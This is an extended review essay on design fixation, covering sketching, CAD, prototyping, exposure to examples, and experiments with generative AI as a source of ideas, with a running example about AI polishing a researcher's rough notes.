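### Designing blindfolded

Expert architects may not depend on rereading their sketches. In *To sketch or not to sketch?*, Bilda, Gero and Purcell (2006) had expert architects design with and without sketching, and found no significant difference in the outcome, the mental activity or the links between ideas. They concluded that sketching is not essential for expert architects early in a design.

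*Reasoning with Internal and External Representations* (Bilda and Gero, 2006) describes the experiment in more detail. Six award-winning architects, each with more than 15 years of practice, designed a house while blindfolded and thinking aloud. They first memorised the brief until they could recite it without mistakes. After 45 minutes they took off the blindfold and had about five minutes to draw the design without changing it. In a separate session, at least a month before or after, they designed another house for the same site while sketching. Three experienced architects then scored the drawings out of ten, unaware that half of the designs came from blindfolded sessions.

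The blindfolded designs averaged 5.0 for innovation and the sketched ones 5.1. The blindfolded designs scored higher for satisfying the brief (7.1 versus 6.0) and for practicality (6.8 versus 5.6). However, every architect designed a house for two artists while blindfolded and a house for a family of seven while sketching. The artists' house may have been easier to get right, so the higher scores may have nothing to do with the blindfold.

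The order of the sessions seems to have mattered too. Three architects wore the blindfold first and three sketched first, and all six scored higher for innovation in their second session, when they already knew the site. The average gain was about half a point, several times the gap between sketching and not sketching. Those who had sketched first also found the blindfolded session more satisfying, and two of them said that thinking without drawing gave them a clearer expression of the solution. Those who began with the blindfold were frustrated, and said that with a pencil they would have seen the problem quickly and their thinking would have gone in a different direction.

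Six architects are enough to refute the claim that nobody can design well without sketching, but too few to show that sketching makes no difference. If researchers simply counted how many of the six did better with a pencil, only a unanimous result would be statistically significant. Even if sketching had no effect, at least five of the six would do better in the same condition 22% of the time by luck. Bilda and Gero say that their results cannot be generalized. The architects were also exceptionally experienced, and 45 minutes covers only the start of a design.

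Larger experiments with simpler tasks also suggest that sketching helps only in some cases. Goldschmidt reviews studies in which people combined three given shapes into a useful object. Anderson and Helstrup found that people produced more objects when they sketched, but not clearly more creative ones. Verstijnen and colleagues, including Goldschmidt, found that sketching made no difference when people placed shapes next to each other. It did help experienced sketchers restructure the shapes, for example by changing their proportions or embedding one in another, but it didn't help people without that experience.

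The blindfold experiment doesn't directly contradict Goel, because Bilda and colleagues compared rough drawings with no drawings, whereas Goel compared rough drawings with exact ones. A design that exists only in an architect's head can still be vague and easy to change. Experts may do well with a rough sketch or with none, and an exact drawing may be what holds them back. No one in either experiment worked under all three conditions.

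### Paper against tablets

Newer digital tools allow freehand drawing, so they lack the restriction Goel imposed. Das, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Digital Sketching Tools on Concept Novelty and Evolution*, gave 40 engineering students 20 minutes to think of ways to froth milk. Half sketched on an iPad and half with pen and paper. The researchers sorted the 308 sketches into 43 kinds of mechanism and scored them for novelty from 1 to 5, with rarer mechanisms scoring higher. The average scores were almost the same, 2.68 for the iPad and 2.62 for paper.

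The sequence of ideas may have differed. On the iPad, 11 of the 13 developments of an earlier idea came directly after the sketch they built on, compared with 5 of 10 on paper. One student copied a stand mixer into the next sketch and changed only the attachment. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 13 of the 40 students developed an earlier idea at all. But in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Assessing Impacts of Digital Sketching on Concept Generation in Early Stage Design*, Das reports significantly more runs of related ideas on tablets than on paper, although the total number of related ideas was similar. That difference disappeared when the designers judged which of their own ideas were related.

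Swapping the attachment on a stand mixer is a lateral transformation by Goel's definition, because it leads to a different machine rather than a more detailed version of the same one. Goel counted such moves as exploration and worried that MacDraw reduced them. Das and colleagues suggest that a tablet may suit developing one concept, while paper may suit exploring the full range of designs. The same behaviour can therefore be classed as exploration or as a failure to explore, depending on how much researchers require a design to change. An assistant that produces variations of a draft in seconds would raise the same question of how different the variations must be to count as exploration.

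These studies provide little evidence about the level of finish, because the tablets did not make the sketches look more finished. In the thesis, pen drawings from a longer exercise were smoother and better proportioned than tablet drawings. Das does mention a concern that using precise computer-aided design software too early can lead to fixation and make designers think a concept is more refined than it is.

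*A Comparison of Digital and Conventional Sketching*, by Self, Evans and Kim, reviews several other comparisons of paper with digital tools, whose findings disagree. Stones and Cassidy found more reinterpretation with conventional sketching in two studies, while Tang and colleagues found no significant difference in how designers worked. Self and colleagues also had industrial design students develop ideas for watches, once with pen and paper and once on a graphics tablet, and analysed eight of the students. The typical student turned attention to the tool 51.5 times on the tablet and 19.5 times on paper. After five minutes on the tablet, one student had only a list of words, which she blamed on her lack of skill with the tool. By the same point in her paper session, she had begun sketching an idea for a clasp.

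This kind of distraction probably explains some of the disagreement, because the studies used different software and people with different amounts of practice. It gives little reason to worry about AI assistants, which take far less work to operate than a drawing program.

### From sketches to written drafts

MacDraw limited what the designers could draw, while an AI assistant changes what its user has already made. The sleep researcher wrote her rough note herself, so she could notice things in it before asking for a clean version, and she can still go back to it. But Goel's designers chose every line of their exact drawings, while the AI chose the thesis of her clean version and where to put coffee in it. Studies of restricted tools may therefore overstate the harm of AI polishing in some respects and understate it in others.

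A closer test, which none of these studies ran, would let designers sketch freely for 20 minutes, give half of them neat versions of their own sketches, and count reinterpretations over the next 40 minutes. The neat versions might even help, because a mistake in the redrawing could prompt an idea, as Naomi's wide dress did. Similarly, the sleep researcher might object to reading that coffee is a "limitation" and realise that it is her best explanation.

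Most early drafts that people give to an assistant are text, which these studies hardly cover. Designers also rely on words more than the research on sketching might suggest. In a diary study by Jonson, cited by Self and colleagues, five students and five practising designers used speech and writing more often than sketching when looking for ideas, though they attributed their limited sketching to their working environment.

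Only part of Goel's theory applies to text. The marks in a sketch are dense, meaning that there can always be another mark halfway between two others. Letters lack this property because English has nothing halfway between an "a" and an "o", so an assistant cannot remove it from a written note. But words can be ambiguous, as sketches can, and a writer can return to a word and choose another meaning. Ideas expressed in words can also shade into one another, as sketched ideas do.

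In the sleep researcher's note, "worse" could mean slower, less accurate or more erratic. If the assistant replaces it with "made more errors", she loses two of those readings. If it writes "impairs memory", the sentence sounds more exact but is about as vague as before, and she could still reinterpret it if she thought to try. Polished prose can therefore look more exact than it is, unlike the lines drawn in MacDraw.

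Ambiguity also causes problems once somebody else has to use the draft. In *Sketching across design domains*, Eckert, Blackwell and colleagues (2012) drew on designers' accounts from many fields and found that differences in how formal a sketch is can lead to misunderstandings. A colleague who mistakes the head for a light bulb may start work on the wrong poster. The sleep researcher might therefore do best to keep "worse" in her own copy while she is still thinking, and ask for a clean version when she needs to send it to somebody.

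## Experiments on fixation with examples, prototypes and finished-looking images

When AI polishes an early draft, the writer sees a finished-looking answer to a question she is still working on. Since 1991, design researchers have studied a similar situation by showing people one solution to a problem and asking them for new ones. These experiments test polishing only indirectly, because the solution usually came from somebody else. But they are better controlled than recordings of designers at work, because some participants saw no solution.

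### Copying a flawed example

The experiments began with *Design fixation*, a 1991 paper by Jansson and Smith. Senior mechanical engineering students had to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Everyone received the written problem, and about half also received a picture of an existing solution. Another experiment used 13 professional engineers. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues recount in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) that people who saw the picture produced about as many designs as those who did not, but their designs were more like the one pictured.

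Some features of the pictured solutions were flawed. For the coffee cup, Jansson and Smith counted how many designs would leak and how many used a straw or a mouthpiece. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) report in *Exposure effects in design idea generation* that features of the examples, even flawed ones, turned up unusually often in all four design problems, and that experienced designers copied them too. Telling people to avoid the specific problem features did not reduce the copying.

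Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues describe three ways people may end up copying: they don't notice they are doing it, they dismiss an alternative because the project is already heading elsewhere, or they deliberately stay with what they know. It is hard to tell these apart by counting copied features. A reminder about coffee would help the sleep researcher if she has forgotten it, but would do little if she remembers it and doesn't want to reorganise a tidy page.

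Warning people about fixation has had mixed success. Viswanathan and Linsey, in *Designing with examples*, found that people fixated more on an example's familiar features, and that warnings reduced fixation only on relatively unfamiliar features. This is discouraging for polishing, since an author is usually familiar with her own thesis. Teaching people about fixation may work better. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, reported that it helped 12 teams of master's students working on three of Jansson and Smith's problems.

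Expertise does not seem to prevent copying. Cherickal Viswanathan's (2012) dissertation, *Cognitive Effects of Physical Models in Engineering Idea Generation*, found that experts and novices copied an example's features to the same extent. Earlier studies had found that experts could escape fixation when given materials meant to counter it, while novices could not.

Viswanathan, Atilola and colleagues found that designers copied undesirable features despite warnings, but identified and fixed the flaws when they built and tested physical versions. Polishing a draft doesn't test its thesis in the way that filling a cup shows whether it leaks.

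### Fewer kinds of idea, but more novel ones

Copying an example does not always make the results worse. In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined the results of 43 design studies in a meta-analysis. They found that examples reduced the variety of ideas, but the ideas people produced were more novel. Their quality was also higher when people copied more from the example. Jansson and Smith had found little difference in the number of ideas between people with and without an example.

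Seeing an example can make people's ideas more novel but less varied. A designer who sees a bicycle rack that uses magnets might then draw five magnetic racks. She has explored only one kind of solution, but few other people would think of it. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single uncommon example may lead people to explore one unusual kind of idea in depth instead of moving between many kinds. Novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common.

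The link between copying and quality is a correlation, and it must depend partly on which example people see, since copying a good rack can produce another good one but copying a leaky cup reproduces the leak. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) likewise proposed in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that some examples restrict people's ideas and others stimulate them.

A fall in variety is therefore weak evidence that polishing has done harm. If the assistant preserves an unusual explanation from a note, the clean version might help the writer develop it. But if the assistant puts a familiar explanation first, as Fourie expects models to do, the writer gets a common example, which Sio and colleagues found less helpful than an uncommon one.

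### Does a more finished-looking example fixate more?

In *Representing analogies to influence fixation and creativity*, Atilola and Linsey (2015) came closest to testing the level of finish by itself. They showed engineering designers an effective example as a computer model, a photograph or a sketch. All three caused fixation, with no significant difference in the amount.

People who saw the more finished images, the computer model or the photograph, produced higher-quality designs than those who saw the sketch. The computer model also encouraged people to identify and copy the features that made the example effective. Atilola and Linsey recommend that collections of good design examples use computer models and photograph-like images instead of sketches.

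This counts against the idea that a finished look itself narrows people's thinking. A non-significant difference does not prove that the three images had the same effect, but nothing in the reported results favours the sketch. However, the example was a good design, and a clear image of a bad one might help people copy its faults just as efficiently.

The sketch in this experiment also showed a solution that somebody had already worked out, whereas a rough note may not contain one yet. The comparison is more like correcting or rewording a draft than restructuring it or filling its gaps. If the result carries over to writing, cleaning up the sleep researcher's grammar would do little harm. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of an assistant choosing a thesis for her.

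Other researchers have varied how abstract or detailed an example is. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, whose own experiment found more fixation among people using an AI image generator, say this can affect how strongly people fixate, citing a 2014 study by Cheng and colleagues. Partial and abstract pictures are hard to interpret as tests of finish because they also show less content. Someone who sees only the handle of a cup has to imagine the rest, so she may copy less because there is less to copy.

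Tests with the most realistic examples, three-dimensional computer models and physical objects, are also scarce, according to *Physical examples in engineering idea generation*. In *Inspiration and fixation*, Vasconcelos and Crilly (2016) reviewed 25 experiments that took a similar approach and found 14 different manipulated variables and widely varying methods and results. One experiment that found no significant difference in fixation should not settle the question for all kinds of finish.

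### Effort already spent

People often stay with a plan because they have already put money, time or effort into it. This sunk cost effect could make someone reluctant to abandon a draft after hours of polishing. Viswanathan and Linsey (2013), in *Role of Sunk Cost in Engineering Idea Generation*, tested whether this effect explains fixation on prototypes. They had previously found no fixation among people who built simple steel-wire models, although observational studies had found it among designers building more complicated things.

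In the new experiment, 110 engineering students tried to think of ways to hold ten sheets of paper together without damaging them. One group of 22 only sketched while generating ideas. A second group also built their ideas out of steel wire, which was fairly quick. A third built them out of plastic, which meant carving a mould and softening plastic pellets in hot water. Two more groups learned to work with wire or plastic but only sketched while generating ideas. This tested whether knowing about the material was enough to narrow the range of ideas.

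Cherickal Viswanathan's dissertation reports two sets of scores, one for everything the students sketched and one for the models alone. The sketching groups built their models afterwards, with help from the experimenters when they ran out of time. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

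| Comparison | All sketched ideas | Built models |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, plastic against wire | lower with plastic (p = 0.08) | lower with plastic (p < 0.04) |
| Variety, plastic against wire | no significant difference (p = 0.35) | significantly lower with plastic |
| Novelty, wire against sketching only | lower with wire (p < 0.001) | no significant difference |
| Variety, wire against sketching only | lower with wire (p < 0.001) | no significant difference |

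The scores for built models fit the sunk cost explanation well, because only the slow material reduced novelty and variety. The scores for sketches fit it less well, because wire and plastic had similar effects on variety, and the difference in novelty was significant only at the 0.1 threshold the dissertation used for that test.

The dissertation attributes the mismatch to ideas that nobody could build with the materials provided, such as clips using electricity or magnetism. Students who only sketched produced more of these ideas than students who built with wire. Once the researchers removed them, the sketches showed the same pattern as the models. But the students had been encouraged to include impossible ideas because these might lead to workable ones, so removing the impossible ideas also removes some of the exploration that building may have discouraged.

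Using plastic meant that the next model would take a lot of work, just as the last one had. A student might choose a small variation to save herself some carving, even if she wasn't attached to anything she had already made. The measure of variety makes the result harder to interpret, because someone with time for fewer models will usually cover fewer kinds of idea.

Building also had a clear benefit. A larger share of students' ideas worked when they built them, and the share was higher with wire than with plastic. In the earlier wire experiment, however, the share fell when people returned to sketching after building and testing. People had used the models to improve the ideas they were working on, but seemed to learn little that they could use without a model.

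If effort commits people to an idea, polishing by machine should commit them less than polishing by hand. The dissertation similarly suggests that a designer describe a prototype and have someone else build it, so that the designer doesn't spend effort on building. An AI assistant fills much the same role for text. It also reduces the effort needed to make the next version, so people should be less committed whether they are protecting past effort or avoiding future effort.

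However, Jansson and Smith's participants copied examples they had put no effort into making. Sunk effort therefore can't be the only cause of fixation, and removing it may not stop people from copying a ready-made answer. The net effect of AI polishing depends on what the writer would otherwise have done. A writer who would have spent all morning perfecting her first page may find a machine's version easier to throw away. The sleep researcher would have left her notes rough, so the AI doesn't replace any polishing of her own, and it gives her an example to copy.

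A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would have some people polish their own notes by hand, give others machine-polished notes with the same level of finish, and leave a third group's notes rough. Everyone would then see evidence for a rival idea. If effort is the main cause of commitment, people with machine-polished notes should switch to the rival idea about as readily as people with rough ones. If a finished page is enough to cause commitment, they should be more reluctant to switch.

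### What engineers report about design software

In one study of computer-aided design (CAD) software, finished-looking drafts took a lot of work to change. *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design* (Robertson and Radcliffe, 2009) describes a case in which one of the researchers worked for extended periods in a team of six engineers designing an experimental rocket engine. As their computer models became more detailed, the engineers resisted ideas that would require large changes to the models, even when those changes would have solved many problems. The three engineers who did not use the advanced 3D software produced more ideas than the three who did, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

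Robertson and Radcliffe also observed that a detailed model on a screen could create an "illusion of completeness", which discouraged creative thinking when the team met around it. An AI assistant can carry a new thesis through a title, headings and several pages of text in seconds, so the effort of revision should matter less. But the illusion could remain, because it depends on how the draft looks to people deciding whether to question it.

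To find out whether other engineers had similar experiences, Robertson and Radcliffe ran an online survey and analysed 212 complete responses. They report good support for three effects: better visualisation and communication, thinking limited or steered by what the software can do, and premature fixation. They report moderate support for a fourth, that long hours at the software leave less room for generating ideas. Just over half of respondents said the power of the software led them to do more than the task needed, while about a quarter said the task's requirements guided them.

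Respondents used CAD less for immature designs than for mature ones, but it was still their most common way of working at the early stage. One feared that modelling so early had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker".

The survey records how engineers say they work, what they would choose in a described situation and what worries them. Robertson and Radcliffe asked about specific situations where possible because people's general impressions are unreliable, but engineers still cannot report alternatives that never occurred to them. Most respondents came from personal contacts and online forums, where about one in ten people who saw the invitation took part, and those with strong opinions about CAD may have been more likely to respond. The survey did not compare the quality of designs made with and without the software, so it does not measure how much good or harm the effects did.

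### Several prototypes before any feedback

Making several versions before improving any of them might help if working on one at a time encourages people to settle. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 33 people, none of them professional designers. Each person made five prototype web advertisements for a design magazine and then a final one. Everyone had the same amount of time and feedback.

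The serial group received feedback after each prototype. The parallel group made three prototypes, received feedback on all three, made two more, and received feedback on those. The researchers then ran the final advertisements on MySpace for 15 days. Magazine editors and advertising professionals also rated the advertisements, without knowing which group had made them.

| Measure | Parallel | Serial |
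|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the first five days, from about 80,000 showings per group | 44 | 26 |
| Clicks per million showings over the campaign | 445 | 398 |
| Average time visitors spent on the magazine's site | 31.3 seconds | 12.9 seconds |
| Average expert rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity among one person's own advertisements (higher means more alike) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Average gain in confidence about designing advertisements | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |

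Dow and colleagues report that parallel work did significantly better on clicks, visiting time and ratings, and led to more varied prototypes. The click evidence is weaker than the large number of showings suggests, because all the clicks came from 33 advertisements and a few catchy ones could account for much of the gap. The experimenters also knew which group each person was in when they chose the feedback. In a later check, outside experts agreed with the experimenters' choices about equally often for both groups.

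The experiment varied when people received feedback but did not vary how finished their prototypes were. It is still relevant to polishing because someone who asks an assistant to improve each note right after writing it works much like the serial group. One serial participant described finding a good idea, improving it after feedback and mostly sticking with it. A parallel participant said that spending little time on each prototype kept them from going into details.

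Feedback and revision are valuable in themselves. *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, 2009) found that people who could revise a design repeatedly did better than people who could not, even with little time. A writer who keeps three notes rough until she can compare them would still want to improve one afterwards.

Variety may not explain why the parallel group did better. The variety of a person's prototypes did not predict the final advertisement's clicks or expert ratings, and people with design experience made less varied prototypes than novices but got better results. Dow and colleagues suggest that seeing feedback on several prototypes together may have helped people learn what works. Parallel participants may also have found the feedback easier to accept, since none of the 16 described it as negative, compared with 8 of the 17 serial participants.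 With only 33 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from variety, but it gives no direct evidence of one.

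## Experiments with AI as a source of ideas and images

Generative AI now lets participants in fixation experiments ask for an example, and for another if the first is no use. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023, and in nearly all of them the AI supplies new ideas or pictures rather than polishing what people have already written or drawn. The results therefore apply to polishing mainly where an assistant fills gaps in a draft, as when it added grogginess to the sleep researcher's page.

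### Sixty people drawing a chatbot avatar

In the experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, 60 people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a robot with 14 features that the researchers could look for in the sketches. A third had no aid, a third could use Google Image Search, and a third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator. The table gives approximate figures for a typical participant, calculated from the paper's statistical estimates.

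| Measure | No aid | Image search | Midjourney | Probability that Midjourney made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the example in a sketch, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | over 99% |
| Different kinds of avatar per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Originality (share of other people who did not draw the same kind) | 86% | 85% | 83% | 97% |

Midjourney probably also lowered the number of sketches (76% probability), but image search lowered it more. The Midjourney group drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly a third. Looking for inspiration took time away from drawing, and Midjourney was slow in May 2023. After adjusting for time spent sketching, the researchers found no evidence that AI reduced the number of sketches.

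The losses in quantity and variety were not unique to AI, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the loss of originality negligible. The clearest result is that people who used Midjourney copied more from the example than people with no aid, and image search had nearly the same effect.

Prompting habits explain some of the copying. The participants wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Two thirds of the prompts repeated words from the brief or mentioned robots, and one person began with "kind loving caring robot". Of the resulting images, 44% showed humanoid robots much like the example. The more of the example's features the latest images contained, the more of them appeared in the next sketch (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because someone set on drawing a robot would ask for robots and then draw one anyway.

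Some participants avoided copying the example but fixated on Midjourney's images instead. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces. Those sketches scored low for fixation because they looked nothing like the robot, but Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". Another participant started with "dragon", moved on to a robot version of Einstein, and finished with an abstract design unlike anything in the brief. If the sleep researcher asks an assistant why naps impair memory, she is in roughly the same position as the participants who typed "robot", and she would do better to ask what else could explain her data.

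Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspect that the rich detail of the images encouraged copying, and they recommend rougher ones. But they did not vary the level of finish, and Atilola and Linsey, who did, found no significant difference in fixation.

### More creative, but no more useful

A later experiment had results more favorable to AI. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 people design social media advertisements for a university research group, once with ChatGPT and its image model DALL-E 3 and once without AI. Each session lasted 25 minutes, and half the participants began with AI. Five members of the research group acted as clients and rated all 105 designs. Another 155 volunteers rated ten designs each. None of the raters knew which designs had involved AI.

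On seven-point scales, the clients rated the AI-supported advertisements about 0.8 points more creative and 1.3 points weirder, and the volunteers rated them 0.9 points more creative and 0.7 points weirder. Neither group found the AI-supported designs more useful, and the estimated difference was practically zero in both. Researchers usually define creativity as a combination of novelty and usefulness, so Fu and colleagues call this result a decoupling of the two. Clients liked the bright colours but complained that some designs were "too busy" or had illegible text. Of the 36 designers, 17 chose an AI-supported design as their best.

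These findings are compatible with the avatar study because the two studies measured different things. A client can find an advertisement weird even if it resembles what everybody else got from the same image model. Fu and colleagues did not measure variety, and participants handed in only about one and a half designs per session, so the experiment provides much evidence about how the results looked but little about how widely people explored.

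After each session, participants also took a test of divergent thinking, in which they listed unusual uses for everyday objects without any AI. The 12 people who had never used AI for design listed an average of 14.3 uses after the AI session and 12.5 after the other session, and their uses covered more categories (12.3 against 10.2). The 24 people with experience showed no significant difference. The gain may be due to chance, since the group was small and this was one of several subgroup comparisons. If it is real, it could come from the novelty of the tool, which would wear off. Experiments on first-time users would then overstate how much AI helps people who use it every day.

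### Help with ideas and help with carrying them out

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two experiments that separated ideation from implementation. In the first, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. They brainstormed and made preliminary sketches during ideation, then refined what they had chosen into a final design during implementation. The researchers randomly assigned them to use an AI image generator for ideation only, implementation only, both or neither. The 84 students who studied design counted as experts. The second experiment used a newer generator and had 120 working designers go through the same stages to advertise a farm product. Professional judges scored the work after each stage on scales from 1 to 7.

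People with AI tried more ideas during ideation. The working designers tried an average of 3.7 with AI and 1.9 without it, the design students 2.9 and 1.9, and the other students 2.3 and 1.6. With or without AI, all three groups took only about one idea forward. Choosing one idea from 3.7 should still beat choosing one from 1.9. If the ideas were as independent as in the ten-hour example, the expected best would rise from about 65 to about 79. Ideas from a single image generator are probably less independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

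After ideation, the working designers' novelty scores were 2.7 points higher with AI, a very large difference on a seven-point scale. Some of it may come from how finished the work looked. People without AI handed in preliminary sketches, while the others had rendered images to use, and in the student experiment AI nearly doubled the scores for visual complexity. Consistent with this, designers who had used AI only for ideation gained 1.1 points less during implementation than designers who never had it, which left them about 1.6 points ahead at the end. They may have settled on something that already looked finished, or they may have had less left to improve.

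AI was less helpful during implementation. It raised novelty by 0.6 points among students from other subjects but brought no significant gain for design students or working designers. Design students took 57% longer with AI than their peers did without it, and working designers took about 15 minutes longer. Screen recordings showed the working designers making 16.3 changes with AI and 13.0 without. The paper attributes this to expertise fixation, in which experts stick to practised methods that clash with how the AI works. But experts may also make more changes because they notice more faults. In either case, a specialist who has an assistant restructure her notes could spend much of the time she saved undoing the changes.

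Over the two stages combined, the working designers gained about 1.6 points of novelty if they had AI for ideation and about 0.9 if they had it only for implementation. This is evidence against a blanket rule of keeping AI out of early work, at least when AI is used to suggest ideas. It doesn't show whether the designers' advertisements became more alike.

### Suggestions in words and in pictures

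The form of a suggestion may matter as much as its timing. In *Sketching with generative AI*, Liu, Kay and colleagues analysed 76 people's drawings of three abstract ideas: time, infinity and trust. Each person drew an idea, wrote a caption, received an AI suggestion based on the caption, and drew the idea again. About half got a sentence from GPT-4, and the rest got a line drawing from DALL-E.

Liu and colleagues found that people's second drawings differed more in meaning from their first when they were given a sentence than when they were given a picture. This was true both when software compared the drawings and when it compared the captions. The lines and shapes changed by similar amounts in both groups, so the difference was in what people chose to draw. Creativity scores rose after sentences but did not change significantly after pictures. Liu and colleagues think that a picture ties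 people to a conventional image, such as a dove for peace, while a sentence leaves them to imagine their own.

The experiment can't show how far people would have moved from their first version by simply trying again, because nobody drew a second version without AI. GPT-4 both wrote the sentences and scored the drawings for creativity, so it might have favoured drawings that followed its own advice, though its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (correlations of about 0.7). The plain black-and-white pictures may also have been duller than what an image generator normally produces.

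It is unclear which group the sleep researcher resembles. Her polished page is text, but like a picture, it leaves her little to fill in. A one-sentence suggestion such as "consider who chooses to nap" would be closer to what worked here.

### Do people's ideas become more alike?

A person can benefit from AI while the pool of ideas shrinks, as in the canteen example. The best-known evidence comes from Doshi and Hauser (2024), who had people write short stories with no AI plot idea, one, or five. According to Polyak and Balkhyoor's summary in *Before the Prompt*, AI ideas made individual stories seem more creative, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories also became more similar to one another. Their similarity score averaged 90.0 without AI, and rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small but, with 293 stories, unlikely to be due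 to chance.

Later studies mostly found the same thing. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI produced less diverse ideas, by an average of 0.86 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call large. Polyak and Balkhyoor also cite a reanalysis of brainstorming experiments by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in which ideas from people using ChatGPT were less diverse on several measures.

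Ideas that come entirely from AI are also less diverse than human ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) finds this in all five datasets it examines, with differences of 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations. Like much of this research, it uses software to convert each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the lists are. Such measures can pick up style as well as content, so if a model always writes in the same tone and sentence patterns, its ideas will look more alike than they are. The same problem would affect a study of polishing, since an assistant could make drafts sound alike without changing what they propose.

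The loss of diversity is not inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment in which AI generated the plot ideas while playing a range of characters. Stories by writers who received these ideas were slightly less alike than stories by unaided writers, though the difference was not statistically significant. With only 97 stories, the experiment could have missed a small loss of diversity, but its estimates make a loss as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely. This suggests that the loss in their experiment came from writers drawing on the same narrow supply of plots. However, these were separate experiments, and they may have differed in ways other than the use of characters.

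In at least one experiment, AI ideas raised diversity. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the advertising study, describes a large experiment in which people who saw AI ideas produced a more diverse pool, although their individual ideas were no more creative. Doshi and Hauser found the reverse on both counts. The effect may depend on how varied people's ideas are without help. If most people would have given the same obvious answer, an unusual suggestion from AI can only make their ideas more varied.

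### Models favour typical answers

Researchers have offered several explanations for why AI ideas might narrow a search. The best supported is that the models' own output is narrow. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a model generates text by predicting what comes next, so its first few ideas pull later ones towards related concepts. Developers also train models on human judgements of their answers, so if the judges prefer familiar answers, the model learns to give them.

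*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested whether ten openly available models could imitate the differences between people. In one task, the models picked the colour that went best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In another, they judged whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and compared politicians in the same way. No model varied as much as people did on the colours. Only a few did on the comparisons, and those had not been trained on preferences. Models with preference training usually varied as little as their counterparts without it, or less.

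Murthy and colleagues tried to increase variety by giving the models different characters to play and making their choices more random. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt worked better than either, but the models' responses were still less varied than people's. Associating colours with words is very different from inventing products or explanations, and these models are much weaker than those of late 2026. But the results are what we would expect if the low diversity of AI ideas came partly from training.

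*Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists users' difficulty in writing good prompts among the causes of repetitive output, along with unbalanced training data and the design of the models. In the avatar study, for example, people kept asking Midjourney for robots, which made repeated robot images hard to avoid. But De Freitas and colleagues report that models produce more varied ideas when prompted to list short ideas first, then make them bolder and more distinct before developing any of them.

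### AI ideas may block a person's own

De Freitas and colleagues also argue that reading typical ideas makes it harder for people to think of their own. Similarly, in memory tests, people who see some of the items on a list often recall fewer of the others. On this view, AI narrows a search both by offering typical ideas and by keeping people's less typical ones from coming to mind.

The evidence for this second effect is thin. De Freitas and colleagues rely on a 1993 study in which people saw examples made by humans, not AI. They also mention a 2026 study by Deng and colleagues in which asking people to make ideas bolder and more distinct had essentially no effect, although the same request works on models. This could be because people's first ideas blocked others, or because they had no others to offer. The copying in the avatar study could also have happened without any blocking. One participant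 said of Midjourney's pictures, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

A better test would ask people to write down some of their own ideas, show half the participants AI ideas on the same subject, and later ask everyone to recall their own ideas and add more. If blocking is real, those who saw AI ideas should recall fewer of their own and add fewer new ones. Early drafts offer some protection because people don't have to remember ideas they have written down. The sleep researcher can find the coffee explanation again by opening her original note, but the note doesn't protect explanations she hadn't yet thought of when she stopped typing.

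### Prompting may force an idea into words too soon

Polyak and Balkhyoor (2026) argue that the narrowing can begin before the AI produces anything. They say new ideas often start as a loose mixture of memories, sensations and feelings that a person cannot yet describe. They call this "heteromorphic imagination". To write a prompt, the person has to put the mixture into ordinary language, which loses some of it, and then into language that gets good results from a model, which loses more.

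Their example is a writer who asks for "a haunting but hopeful scene about memory". By typing that, the writer has already narrowed much vaguer possibilities to a recognisable type of scene. The model's reply adds detail and feels like an expansion, but the choice that mattered came earlier. If many people describe their half-formed ideas in similar phrases, their results will converge even if the model isn't biased towards typical answers.

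Polyak and Balkhyoor present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it directly. They cite evidence that disrupting a brain network involved in spontaneous thought can make people's ideas less original, but they acknowledge that this does not show that prompting affects the network. The short, generic prompts in the avatar study are not good evidence for the hypothesis, because participants had a written brief and mostly took their words from it instead of translating a vague idea of their own.

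The hypothesis makes predictions that an experiment could test. People who prompt an AI immediately should produce more at first than people who wait, but their work should be less varied across the group or less original later. The difference should be largest for novices, people in a hurry, and tasks whose aim isn't settled yet. Tools that accept sketches, sounds or fragments should do less harm than a chat window that requires an instruction.

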